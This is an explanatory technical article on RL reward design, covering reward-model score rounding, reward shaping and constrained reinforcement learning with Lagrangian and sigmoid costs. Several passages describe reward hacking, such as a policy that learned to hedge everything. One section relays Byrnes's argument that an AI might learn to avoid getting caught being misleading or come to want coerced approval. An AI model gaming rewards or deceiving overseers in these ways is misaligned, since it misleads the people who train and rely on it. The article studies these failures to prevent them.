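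$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\bigl(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\bigr), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. A gap of 0 between two answers' scores predicts an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that 73 per cent of annotators will pick the higher-scoring answer.

Gaps therefore have a meaning in principle, but they often lose it during training. Once the model orders all its training pairs correctly, doubling every score raises the probability it assigns to the annotators' choices, so the size of the gaps depends partly on when training stopped. Annotators also have to pick a winner when two answers are equally good. If they choose at random, the gap that best fits their choices is zero, but if they tend to favour the longer answer or the more familiar name, the reward model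 learns a gap unrelated to quality.

### Equally good answers with different scores

Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The tournament has several events, each with its own winner, and six of their eight candidate answers are correct. The table lists seven of the eight, with scores from two widely used reward models.

| Answer | Correct? | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
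|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Skywork V1 scores Djokovic 18 points higher than Farah, although both won. Taken literally, that gap means one annotator in 66 million would pick Farah.

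Two measures separate the ways a reward model can go wrong. Let $u$ be an answer's true quality, and let $\epsilon$ be a tolerance below which a gap counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two answers scores higher, and specificity is the chance that two equally good answers tie:

$$D(\epsilon) = \Pr\bigl(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = \Pr\bigl(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\bigr)$$

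A model with low specificity is oversensitive. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83 per cent on the Wimbledon prompt but a specificity of only 25 per cent. Benchmarks mostly measure discriminative ability. The best reward models match annotators' choices on 94 per cent of RewardBench, a standard test, but most of its questions are based on the assumption that one answer is better than the others.

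Even a perfect ranker can be oversensitive. Viswanathan and colleagues show this with a model in which quality takes whole-number values and the score adds a bounded error $\eta$:

$$r(y) = s\,u(y) + d + \eta(y), \qquad |\eta(y)| < s/2$$

If $s = 10$, $d = 0$, and wrong answers have quality 0 while right ones have quality 1, then wrong answers score between −5 and 5 and right ones between 5 and 15. Every right answer therefore outranks every wrong one. But two right answers can score 6 and 14, a gap of 8 even though their quality is the same, while a right and a wrong answer can score 5.5 and 4.5, a gap of only 1.

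If the errors are spread evenly over their range, the scores of two equally good answers differ by more than a tolerance of $\epsilon s$ with probability $(1-\epsilon)^2$, which is 81 per cent at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Raising the tolerance improves specificity but reduces discrimination, and their average never exceeds five sixths. A single threshold at 5 makes both perfect. A threshold at 10 would be a poor choice because it separates half of all pairs of right answers and gives half of the right answers the same reward as the wrong ones.

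With normally distributed errors, no threshold separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 5, half the distance between the two quality levels. By the paper's formulas, the raw score ranks a right answer above a wrong one 92 per cent of the time and below it 8 per cent. With a threshold halfway between the levels, the right answer scores higher 71 per cent of the time, ties 27 per cent and scores lower 2.5 per cent. Rounding removes most of the reversals but also turns many correct comparisons into ties.

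### Rounding with dropout

A designer doesn't know where the quality levels lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which scores the reward model can't reliably tell apart. They use dropout, which switches off a small random share of a network's units. Their method, reward clustering, processes each group of answers as follows:

1. Score every answer four times with 2 per cent dropout. The variation between passes gives each answer a standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$ to go with its score $\hat\mu_i$.
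2. For each pair of answers, calculate the probability that their scores lie within a margin $\Delta$ of each other, treating the scores as independent normal variables. If $g = \hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j$ is the gap between the two scores and $v = \hat\sigma_i^2 + \hat\sigma_j^2$ is its variance, this probability is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta - g}{\sqrt{v}}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-\Delta - g}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

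3. Merge answers into clusters, but only while this probability exceeds a minimum $p^*$ for every pair in the cluster.
4. Order the clusters by average score and give their members consecutive whole numbers as rewards.

For Skywork V1, the researchers used $\Delta = 10$ and $p^* = 0.8$. If dropout gives every answer in the Wimbledon table a standard deviation of 2, the method forms two clusters, with Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in the upper cluster and the other four in the lower. This removes the spurious gap between Djokovic and Hsieh. It doesn't help Cabal and Farah, who share the lower reward with two players who didn't win, because the reward model's error on them is larger than the margin.

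With ArmoRM, the margin was 0.08, which is wider than the range of scores on this prompt. Unless dropout makes those scores vary a lot, all the answers tie and the prompt produces no update. Missing that update loses little here, because ArmoRM barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The whole-number rewards also discard the size of large gaps, because neighbouring clusters always get rewards one point apart, whether their scores differ by 11 or by 30. The extra passes increased average training time by 15 per cent.

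### What rounding did in tests and in training

Viswanathan and colleagues first tested four reward models on the RewardBench 2 prompts that have several right answers. They counted two scores as tied if they differed by at most a tenth of the spread of scores on that prompt, and compared clustering with splitting the scores at the median.

| Reward model | Discrimination: raw | Clustered | Median cut | Specificity: raw | Clustered | Median cut |
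|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 67.6% | 42.4% | 52.5% | 60.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 67.3% | 45.2% | 50.4% | 60.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 66.5% | 41.4% | 78.5% | 59.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 65.7% | 35.4% | 56.0% | 58.7% |

The median cut does badly because it passes half of the answers no matter how many are right. If six of eight answers are right, it fails two of the right ones. For all four models, clustering has a higher average on the two measures than the raw score does, though the gain for Skywork V2 is only 1.5 points. Averaging the four dropout scores without clustering didn't help, so the benefit comes from the clustering.

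Clustering looks worse on the benchmark's own accuracy measure, which is the share of prompts where every right answer outscores every wrong one. It lowered that share from 99 to 75 per cent for Skywork V1 and from 83 to 35 per cent for GRM. Training is a better test, because a single tie between a right and a wrong answer fails the prompt, so this measure heavily penalises any rounded score.

For the first training test, the researchers planted a flaw in the reward models by training them on a mixture of two kinds of comparison. In most pairs, one answer followed precise instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 10 or 20 per cent, the answers were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly".

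At 20 per cent, the policy trained on raw scores learned to hedge heavily and got worse at following instructions as training continued. Early in training, it answered one riddle with "most likely a Casino", but by the end its answer was a string of clauses that each contained "possibly". At 10 per cent, its accuracy still fell, but it hedged less obviously. With rounded scores, the policy hedged a little but stayed accurate at both levels. Clipping extreme scores worked well at 10 per cent but failed badly at 20 per cent.

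A plausible mechanism is GRPO's amplification of small gaps, since only the hedging separates answers that are equally correct.

Even much smaller preferences can influence a policy. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small language models to write lists of invented words or numbers. The rewards came from a judge model that they had prompted or fine-tuned to favour one animal. This preference made up only 0.4 to 4 per cent of the judge's total effect on training. In 17 of 46 conditions, the trained model's preference still moved detectably towards that animal, compared with a run whose judge favoured another. The shifts were small, and one that the researchers give as an example changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent. The transfer disappeared when they removed only the difference between the judges' scores. Small gaps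 can therefore push in a consistent direction instead of averaging out, although Kim and Choi didn't test whether rounding the scores would stop the transfer.

Viswanathan and colleagues then used the four real reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, on either raw or rounded scores. They tested it on IFEval (following instructions), GSM8K and MATH, with two strengths of KL penalty and three random seeds, which gave 24 comparisons. Training on rounded scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and the differences in the other 14 were within error.

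"Within error" covers some large differences. These are the MATH results for three of the reward models, where the untrained model scores 47.2:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Raw scores | Rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
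| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |

The 18-point drop for Skywork V2 counts as within error because one of the three runs failed. The model from that run answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. The same problem occurred with ArmoRM on MATH when using rounded scores and the weaker penalty. Training on raw scores produced such failures more often.

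The table shows the clearest gain from rounding for GRM with the weaker KL penalty. In that case, training on GRM's raw scores made the model worse than it was before training, and rounding recovered most of the loss. A stronger KL penalty recovered more and needs no extra compute.

The results come from one base model and one algorithm. Since GRPO amplifies small gaps, rounding may help less with an algorithm that doesn't.

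### The case for keeping the decimals

Rounding also removes small but real differences. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two proof steps whose true scores are 3.6 and 4.4. Both round to 4, although one is better.

They work with a judge that is itself a language model and writes a critique followed by a whole-number score from 1 to 5. Before it writes the score, the model assigns a probability to each of the five digits. Instead of reading only the digit it writes, they take the average:

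$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i \cdot P(i)$$

If a judge puts 40 per cent probability on 3 and 60 per cent on 4, the score is the weighted average, 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general argument that taking only the most likely score discards the rest of the distribution. For example, a judge that splits its probability between 4 and 5 and one that splits it between 3 and 4 may both output 4.

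Ji and colleagues trained a small judge this way to assess steps in formal proofs. The judge ranked a correct proposal above a flawed one in 84.6 per cent of pairs, against 78.5 per cent for a judge that wrote whole numbers. The two judges also had different training labels, because only the first learned from the experts' fractional scores. A third model, which learned from those scores but wrote no critique, reached 81.2 per cent. Ji and colleagues left reinforcement learning with these scores to future work.

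Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small Qwen models with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge model assessed each answer against a list of criteria, marking each criterion either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. The finer scale produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons: seven of the eight with the stronger of two judges, and three of the eight with the weaker one. Most of the differences were small, and the largest gain with the stronger judge was from 0.557 to 0.589.

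The stronger judge's verdicts were less accurate on the finer scale, yet the policies improved. The finer scale produced fewer ties in every setting, which probably explains the gain. Reducing ties can matter a lot with whole-number judges. In a test of 21 scoring methods for research ideas, *IdeaReward* (2026) found that such judges often tied on more than 40 to 60 per cent of comparisons, while its own continuous reward models tied on about 1 per cent or fewer. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a judge adds nothing to the ranking when it gives every answer in a group the same score.

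These results contradict the rounding experiments less directly than they seem to. A true-or-false mark puts its boundary in the same place regardless of the judge's errors, while clustering is meant to merge only the scores that the reward model can't separate. But clustering can merge too much. If a policy improves in steps worth 2 points each and the margin is 10, the better answers tie with the worse ones, and the policy may never start to improve. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that rounding could slow learning and lower a model's peak ability. They chose their margins using only 13 hand-written prompts.

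Designers can check their reward model before choosing a margin. They can sample pairs of answers from the current policy, have people compare them without seeing the scores, and group the pairs by score gap. If people prefer the higher-scoring answer only half the time when the gap is below 2, gaps of that size carry no information about quality. If they prefer it 60 per cent of the time, the choice of margin depends on whether the errors in the other 40 per cent follow a pattern. Scattered errors average out over many updates, so small score differences are worth keeping. If the wrongly favoured answers are mostly longer or more hedged, the policy can learn to produce such answers, and a wider margin is safer.

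### Squashing the score or collecting better labels

Rounding removes small gaps and keeps large ones. A bounded transformation does the reverse, by shrinking differences between very high scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare each answer's score with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference answer from the model before reinforcement learning:

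$$r_{\text{RL}} = \operatorname{sigmoid}(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this reward is the predicted chance that an annotator would prefer the new answer to the reference. Raising the new answer's score from level with the reference to 1 point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 5 points above to 6 adds only 0.004. The agent therefore gains little by pushing scores very high, where Fu and colleagues found reward hacking more likely.

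They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, an algorithm that uses a critic, for one pass through the data. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the model before this training.

| Treatment of the score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from the reference | 70.8% |

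Clipping probably failed because its limits rise with the average score, so the agent can keep pushing scores up. A fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking in a separate test.

The sigmoid mainly made training last longer before it went wrong. It had a limited effect on the best checkpoint of each run, and made little difference on Qwen3-4B, which didn't collapse without it. The benefit was also smaller under GRPO, which Fu and colleagues suggest is because GRPO has no critic to destabilise. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would undo much of the squashing. If seven answers score 5 above the reference and one scores 6 above, the best answer's advantage is about 2.65 with or without the sigmoid.

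A sigmoid doesn't remove oversensitivity, because two equally good answers with different scores still get different rewards. It can also change which behaviour is best. Always scoring 2 above the reference gets a reward of 0.88, while being equally likely to score 0 or 5 above it gets an average reward of 0.75, despite the higher average score.

Another option is to ask annotators how much better one answer is. Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", with a middle level for answers that are about equal. Training learns the boundaries between levels together with the scores. In the symmetric version, if $g$ is the gap between two scores and $\zeta$ is the first boundary above zero, the predicted chance of "about equal" is

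$$\Pr(\text{about equal}) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(\zeta - g) - \operatorname{sigmoid}(-\zeta - g)$$

At $\zeta = 1$, this is 46 per cent for a gap of 0 and 10 per cent for a gap of 3. Training the reward model on these labels therefore favors similar scores for equally good answers, which training on forced choices doesn't.

On RewardBench, the best version made 282 errors, against 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When it was wrong, the average gap between the scores was also smaller, at 0.5 instead of 3.8. Some of that fall may only reflect a change of scale, since the method penalises large boundaries, which also tends to keep the scores small. Learning the boundaries during training worked much better than fitting them to a finished reward model. The jointly trained model predicted the level to within one step on 72.5 per cent of test pairs, compared with 48 to 49 per cent for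 the best model whose boundaries were fitted afterwards. Within two steps, the figures were 93 and 78 per cent.

The scores are still continuous, so an agent trained directly on them would receive rewards that differ by small amounts. A designer could round the scores using the learned boundary $\zeta$ as the margin, which would then be based on thousands of human labels instead of a few prompts. Afsharrad and colleagues evaluated their models only on benchmarks, so the effect on a trained policy is unknown.

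### When fitting the reward too well is the problem

All these methods try to make the score a better guide, but Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that learning any flawed reward too thoroughly is dangerous. Byrnes considers a hypothetical AI with two learning processes. One builds a picture of the world, and the other adjusts what the AI wants until its wants predict reward. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the AI's wants match the reward function, including its mistakes. For example, if the reward includes human approval, the AI may come to want coerced approval.

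Byrnes also sees problems with the obvious response, which is to stop adjusting the AI's wants at some point. The AI's final goals then depend on the order in which it learned things. They may also rest on loose concepts such as "human flourishing", which could carry over badly to situations unlike any in training.

Byrnes also doesn't expect the usual remedies for overfitting to work, such as stopping training early or adding dropout. These remedies depend on the learner picking up the intended pattern before the flaws. But "don't get caught being misleading" may be no more complicated than "don't be misleading", and an AI might well learn it first, because being caught has immediate consequences. A working remedy would have to block particular updates and allow others.

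Rounding does this to a limited extent by blocking updates that depend on score gaps below the margin. That is enough to restrain a weak preference for hedging, but it does not stop an exploit that earns a much higher score, because the exploit forms its own cluster at the top. Dropout may not reveal the error either, because all four passes use nearly the same network and can be wrong in the same way. If a misleading answer and an honest one score alike, rounding makes them tie, so training does not favor the honest one.

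## Choose between yes-or-no and graded constraints

Sometimes a designer wants to rule a behaviour out, not just score it lower. For example, a delivery robot might have to reach its goal as fast as possible while almost never entering a danger zone. The designer can add a second signal, called the cost, and limit how much of it the agent may accumulate. An indicator cost is 1 when the agent violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. A graded cost increases as the violation gets larger or nearer.

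### The budget and the multiplier

In a constrained decision problem, the agent maximises its return while its expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

The most common way to solve this turns the budget into a price. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that the agent loses for each unit of cost:

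$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. After each policy update, the algorithm measures the cost and adjusts the price, with a step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\bigr)$$

Suppose a robot that drives at speed $x$ has an expected return of $4x - x^2/2$ and an expected cost of $x$, and the budget is 1. Without the constraint, its best speed is 4. With a multiplier of $\lambda$ on the cost, its best speed is $4 - \lambda$, so a multiplier of 3 brings its best speed down to 1, the fastest the budget allows.

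If the agent takes a long time to satisfy the constraint, the multiplier $\lambda$ can grow very large, which makes learning unstable. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez et al., 2019) avoids this by dividing the objective by $1 + \lambda$, so that the weights on the two terms always add up to 1.

Switching between an indicator and a graded cost usually changes the scale of the cost, which alone can change training. If the cost and the budget both shrink tenfold, the multiplier has to be ten times larger to have the same effect, but each update moves it only a tenth as far. The multiplier therefore responds a hundred times more slowly unless the designer also raises $\alpha$.

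### What each cost limits

The choice of cost affects which policies the budget allows. Suppose one policy violates the constraint ten times in an episode, by 0.01 each time, and another violates it twice, by 0.5 each time.

| Policy | Indicator cost | Depth cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten shallow violations | 10 | 0.1 |
| Two deep violations | 2 | 1.0 |

A budget of 5 violations allows only the second policy, while a depth budget of 0.5 allows only the first. The count is the right measure if every violation triggers an emergency stop, but depth is better if damage grows with the force of an impact.

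At a budget of zero, the yes-or-no and graded costs allow the same policies. Neither cost can be negative, so the expected total is zero only if the agent never violates the constraint. The choice between them then affects only training.

An average can also hide how violations are spread over episodes. A policy that violates the constraint once in every episode has the same expected count as one that makes ten violations in every tenth episode, but the first is never safe for a whole episode and the second is safe 90 per cent of the time. A chance constraint limits this probability directly:

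$$\Pr\bigl(h(s_t) < 0 \text{ for } t = 1, \ldots, N\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $h(s)$ measures how far the state is outside the safe region and is negative inside it. The constraint amounts to an indicator cost for the whole episode with a budget of $\delta$. In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) used such a constraint for a simulated car that had to stay more than 2 metres behind the car in front for 40 time steps, with a probability of 90 or 99.9 per cent.

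Averages over time steps raise the same issue. A robot can meet a minimum average speed by alternating between walking too slowly and too fast. Bohez and colleagues prevent this by learning a separate multiplier for each state.

### Why a zero budget can leave violations

He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, trained simulated robots to reach goals while avoiding hazards. They used PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a multiplier as above, and CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which restricts each policy update so that the predicted cost stays within the budget. With a budget of 0.5, both algorithms brought the average cost down to about 0.5. With a budget of zero, both still violated the constraint after training converged.

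He and colleagues blame indicator costs for this, but their experiments don't fully support that explanation. According to their appendix, the cost of entering a hazard zone was the agent's depth inside it, and only collisions with pillars had an indicator cost. Violations persisted in both kinds of task. Both costs are zero until the agent violates the constraint, so they provide less to learn from as violations become rare. If the agent makes one violation in 10,000 steps, a batch of 30,000 steps contains about three.

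The researchers then tried costs that apply before a violation. With $D_t$ as the distance to the nearest hazard, the main one was

$$c_t = \max(D_{t-1} - D_t,\, 0)$$

which is the distance the robot moved towards the hazard. They also tried a stepped version and a version that could be negative, all with a budget of zero.

| Cost of each step | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | violations remain | violations remain |
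| Distance moved towards the hazard | no violations, poor reward | almost no violations, satisfactory reward |
| 1 unless the robot moved away | no violations, very poor reward | almost no violations, very poor reward |
| Distance moved towards the hazard, negative if away | violations remain | violations remain |

The second and third rows come close to isolating the effect of granularity. Grading the cost made little difference to safety but allowed PPO-Lagrangian to keep most of its reward. A plausible reason is that a robot usually has to pass near some hazard to reach its goal, and under the stepped cost, moving a millimetre closer incurs the same cost as moving at full speed. The two costs don't penalise quite the same behaviour, though, because standing still incurs a cost of 1 under the stepped version and 0 under the graded one.

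The last version fails because the intermediate distances cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so the total is just the starting distance minus the final distance. A robot can therefore cross a hazard and make up for it by driving away afterwards.

CPO still reduced reward, so He and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find a better cost. The search trained agents with each of 50 small neural networks as an extra cost. It kept the networks that led to the fewest violations and varied them to produce the next generation. The winning network added a cost in a band around each hazard. With it, both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations in the original task and in three others with new goals or obstacles, though they lost some reward. The network also worked with a car-like robot. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, and CPO never learned the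 task.

Neither algorithm reduced the combined cost to zero. The robots kept entering the extra band, but they stayed out of the hazards inside it. With a hand-made margin three times the standard size, the robots also avoided all violations but earned less reward. Penalizing the agent before it reached the real boundary was therefore what helped, and a designer can do that with either a yes-or-no or a graded cost.

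Lowering the budget below zero was less effective. CPO reached zero violations at a budget of −1 but lost a lot of reward, and PPO-Lagrangian didn't improve.

### Why cost swings around the budget

Each multiplier update uses the cost of an earlier policy, and this delay can make training oscillate. In the speed example, let $\alpha = 1$. If the robot fully adapts to each new multiplier before the algorithm measures its cost, the multiplier goes from 0 to 3 in one update and stays there. If each measurement instead comes from the policy that suited the previous multiplier, the multiplier overshoots to 6, and the robot's speed eventually repeats the cycle 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1. The average cost over this cycle is exactly 1, so someone who saw only the average could conclude that the robot respects the budget. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.25 stops the oscillation, but the multiplier then takes eight updates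 to come within 0.1 of the right value.

Overshoot is especially hard to undo when the constraint is strict. Peng and colleagues describe a policy that must be safe 99.9 per cent of the time. If it is safe only half the time, one update adds 0.499 to the running sum of violations. Once it is perfectly safe, each update subtracts only 0.001, so undoing that one addition takes 499 updates, during which the agent is too cautious. With a budget of zero and a cost that can't be negative, the multiplier never comes down.

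Their remedy responds to the current violation as well as the running sum, and stops adding to the sum while the violation is large. In the car-following task, the resulting policy met both safety levels without regular oscillation, while the ordinary Lagrangian method kept oscillating at the 90 per cent level.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, add an estimate of how the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier, and correct for it. They also replace the fixed budget with one that starts at the agent's current cost $C_0$ and falls smoothly. If the cost isn't changing at the start, the budget at time $t$ is

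$$d(t) = d + (C_0 - d)(1 + kt)\,e^{-kt}$$

where $k$ sets the speed. For an agent that starts at a cost of 50 and has a final budget of 25, the temporary budget is 43 at $kt = 1$, 30 at $kt = 3$ and 26 at $kt = 5$. Zhang and colleagues report up to 74 per cent fewer violations during training, with violations up to 89 per cent smaller. These are best cases. The schedule also deliberately allows violations early on, so it suits a simulator better than a real machine.

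Solving for the best multiplier exactly, instead of adjusting it in small steps, makes the swings worse. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For a fixed policy with cost $C$ and budget $d$, the exact multiplier minimises $\lambda(d - C)$ between 0 and some maximum, so it is 0 whenever the cost is below the budget and at its maximum whenever the cost is above. This makes the penalty stepped even though the cost is graded. With a budget of 25, raising the cost from 24.9 to 25.1 moves the multiplier from 0 to its maximum. If the maximum is 10, the robot in the speed example alternates between speeds of 4 and 0.

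Adding $\lambda^2/(2\beta)$ to the expression being minimised makes the best multiplier $\beta \max(0, C - d)$, up to the same maximum, so the multiplier rises gradually. With this change alone, it stays at zero until the average cost $C$ exceeds the budget $d$. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second average, $m$, which gives more weight to the costs of high-return episodes, and switch the multiplier on when $C + m > d$. If high-return episodes cost about as much as the rest, $m$ is close to $C$, so the multiplier switches on when $C$ passes about half the budget.

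On HASARD, a benchmark of first-person tasks, their method earned a higher average reward than human players in 6 of 18 settings while staying within the budget. The method is therefore competitive, but we can't tell from a comparison with humans how much the smoother multiplier contributed.

### Penalties and barriers

A relaxation replaces a hard constraint with a softer one that is easier to optimise. The simplest relaxations subtract a penalty from the return instead of adjusting a multiplier. The table shows three of them applied to the speed example, where the right answer is 1.

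| Relaxation | Subtracted from the return | Strength | Resulting speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty | $\frac{K}{2}\max(0, x-1)^2$ | $K = 10$ | 1.27 |
| Quadratic penalty | $\frac{K}{2}\max(0, x-1)^2$ | $K = 100$ | 1.03 |
| Exact penalty | $K\max(0, x-1)$ | $K = 2$ | 2 |
| Exact penalty | $K\max(0, x-1)$ | $K = 4$ | 1 |
| Log barrier | $-\mu\log(1-x)$ | $\mu = 1$ | 0.70 |
| Log barrier | $-\mu\log(1-x)$ | $\mu = 0.1$ | 0.97 |

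If the constraint limits the return, a quadratic penalty always leaves a small violation because the penalty's slope is zero at the boundary. Raising the weight $K$ shrinks the violation but makes training less stable. Peng and colleagues tried weights of 12 and 80 in the car-following task. The agent did not reliably meet the safety level with either weight, and the larger one also caused oscillation.

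An exact penalty gives the right answer once $K$ exceeds the correct multiplier, which is 3 here, but its slope changes abruptly at the boundary. With $K = 4$, the objective rises at a rate of 3 just inside the budget and falls at a rate of 1 just outside, so fixed-size updates keep crossing the boundary.

A log barrier keeps the agent inside the budget, and the agent gets closer to the limit as $\mu$ shrinks. The barrier requires a starting policy that already satisfies the constraint. It also breaks easily when cost estimates are noisy, because a single estimate above the budget makes the logarithm undefined.

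These penalties change how the total cost counts against the return, but not the granularity of the cost at each step. If that cost is an indicator, an algorithm that differentiates it still gets a gradient of zero.

### Replacing the indicator with a smooth curve

The usual fix is to replace the indicator with a sigmoid of width $w$:

$$c_w(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h(s)/w}}$$

A narrow sigmoid is closer to the indicator, but it is also flatter everywhere except near the boundary.

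| Position | Indicator | Cost, $w = 0.1$ | Slope, $w = 0.1$ | Cost, $w = 0.01$ | Slope, $w = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 inside | 0 | 0.27 | 2.0 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| At the boundary | jumps | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 0.1 outside | 1 | 0.73 | 2.0 | 0.99995 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 outside | 1 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 1.00 | about 0 |

The wide sigmoid has a useful slope over a larger region, but it also penalises safe behaviour. An agent that stays 0.1 inside the safe region for 100 steps accumulates a total cost of 27, which would exceed a budget of 25 without ever violating the constraint. With the narrow sigmoid, the same behaviour has a total cost of 0.005.

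Chance constraints are even more sensitive to the width, because a smooth version multiplies together the safety scores of all the steps. At a width of 0.1, each of these safe steps gets a score of 0.73, and the product over 40 steps is about 0.000004. At a width of 0.01, the product is 0.998.

A plain sigmoid also understates small violations, since a state just outside the boundary gets a value of only about 0.5. *Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2022) scales and shifts the curve so that it equals 1 at the boundary. The curve then never falls below the indicator, so a plan that satisfies the smooth constraint also satisfies the real one.

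Average value-at-risk, also known as conditional value-at-risk, is another safe approximation. If violations may happen with a probability of at most 5 per cent, it requires the average of $h$ over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes to be at most zero. This guarantees the original chance constraint and is easier to optimise, because it is the tightest convex approximation. But it can be much too strict. Wang and colleagues give an example with four outcomes:

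| Distance outside the safe region | Probability | Indicator | Bound from average value-at-risk | Shifted sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 60% | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| −2.67 | 30% | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| −0.33 | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2% | 1 | 7 | 1.33 |
| Estimated chance of violation | | 2% | 14% | 3.7% |

Average value-at-risk overestimates the chance of a violation by a factor of 7 and rejects a plan that meets the 5 per cent limit. The sigmoid overestimates it by a factor of 1.85 and accepts the plan. The gap is this large because the problem has so few outcomes and the unlikely one lies far outside the boundary, so these factors won't carry over to other problems.

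Average value-at-risk is strict here because it accounts for the depth of a violation, which the chance constraint ignores. If deeper violations are worse, the designer might want to use average value-at-risk as the constraint itself instead of as an approximation of the chance constraint.

### Tighten gradually, but not too late

A common compromise starts with a loose approximation and sharpens it in stages. Cao and Zavala (2020), in *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs*, tested this on a planning problem in which a farmer divides land between three crops. The plan had to earn at least $50,000 with 95 per cent probability. They first solved the problem with average value-at-risk, then with a modified sigmoid that became roughly twice as steep at each stage.

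| Stage | Expected profit | Chance of earning $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value-at-risk | $76,455 | 97.8% |
| Sigmoid, first stage | $78,396 | 97.4% |
| Sigmoid, third stage | $82,141 | 96.5% |
| Sigmoid, sixth stage | $85,472 | 95.3% |
| Exact constraint | $86,431 | 95.0% |

Every stage met the requirement, and the final one recovered about 90 per cent of the profit lost to the first approximation. Sharpening the sigmoid further made the solver unstable. The researchers then tried a similar sigmoid with a fixed width on a much larger problem, the control of a wind turbine. The widest versions had no feasible solution, and the narrowest caused numerical trouble. The best fixed width did better than average value-at-risk but worse than gradual sharpening.

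In *Taylor approximation for chance constrained optimization problems governed by partial differential equations*, Chen and Ghattas (2020) plan how much groundwater to pump without damaging the aquifer. They approximate the yes-or-no constraint with a sigmoid, and make the sigmoid steeper and a quadratic penalty stronger together in stages. After each stage, they measure the chance of a violation with the exact indicator to decide whether to stop. They need this check because the smooth constraint can be satisfied when the exact one is violated, or the reverse.

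Both of these studies solve planning problems with standard optimisers. A reinforcement learning agent also has to explore, so the timing of the tightening matters. Suppose an agent trains with a width of 0.1 and settles 0.1 outside the boundary because the extra reward there is worth the penalty. If the designer now cuts the width to 0.01, the slope at that position falls from 2.0 to 0.005. The multiplier would have to grow more than 400-fold to push the agent back as hard as before. An agent that learns from random variation in its actions has the same difficulty if that variation has already shrunk, because its actions then almost never reach the boundary.

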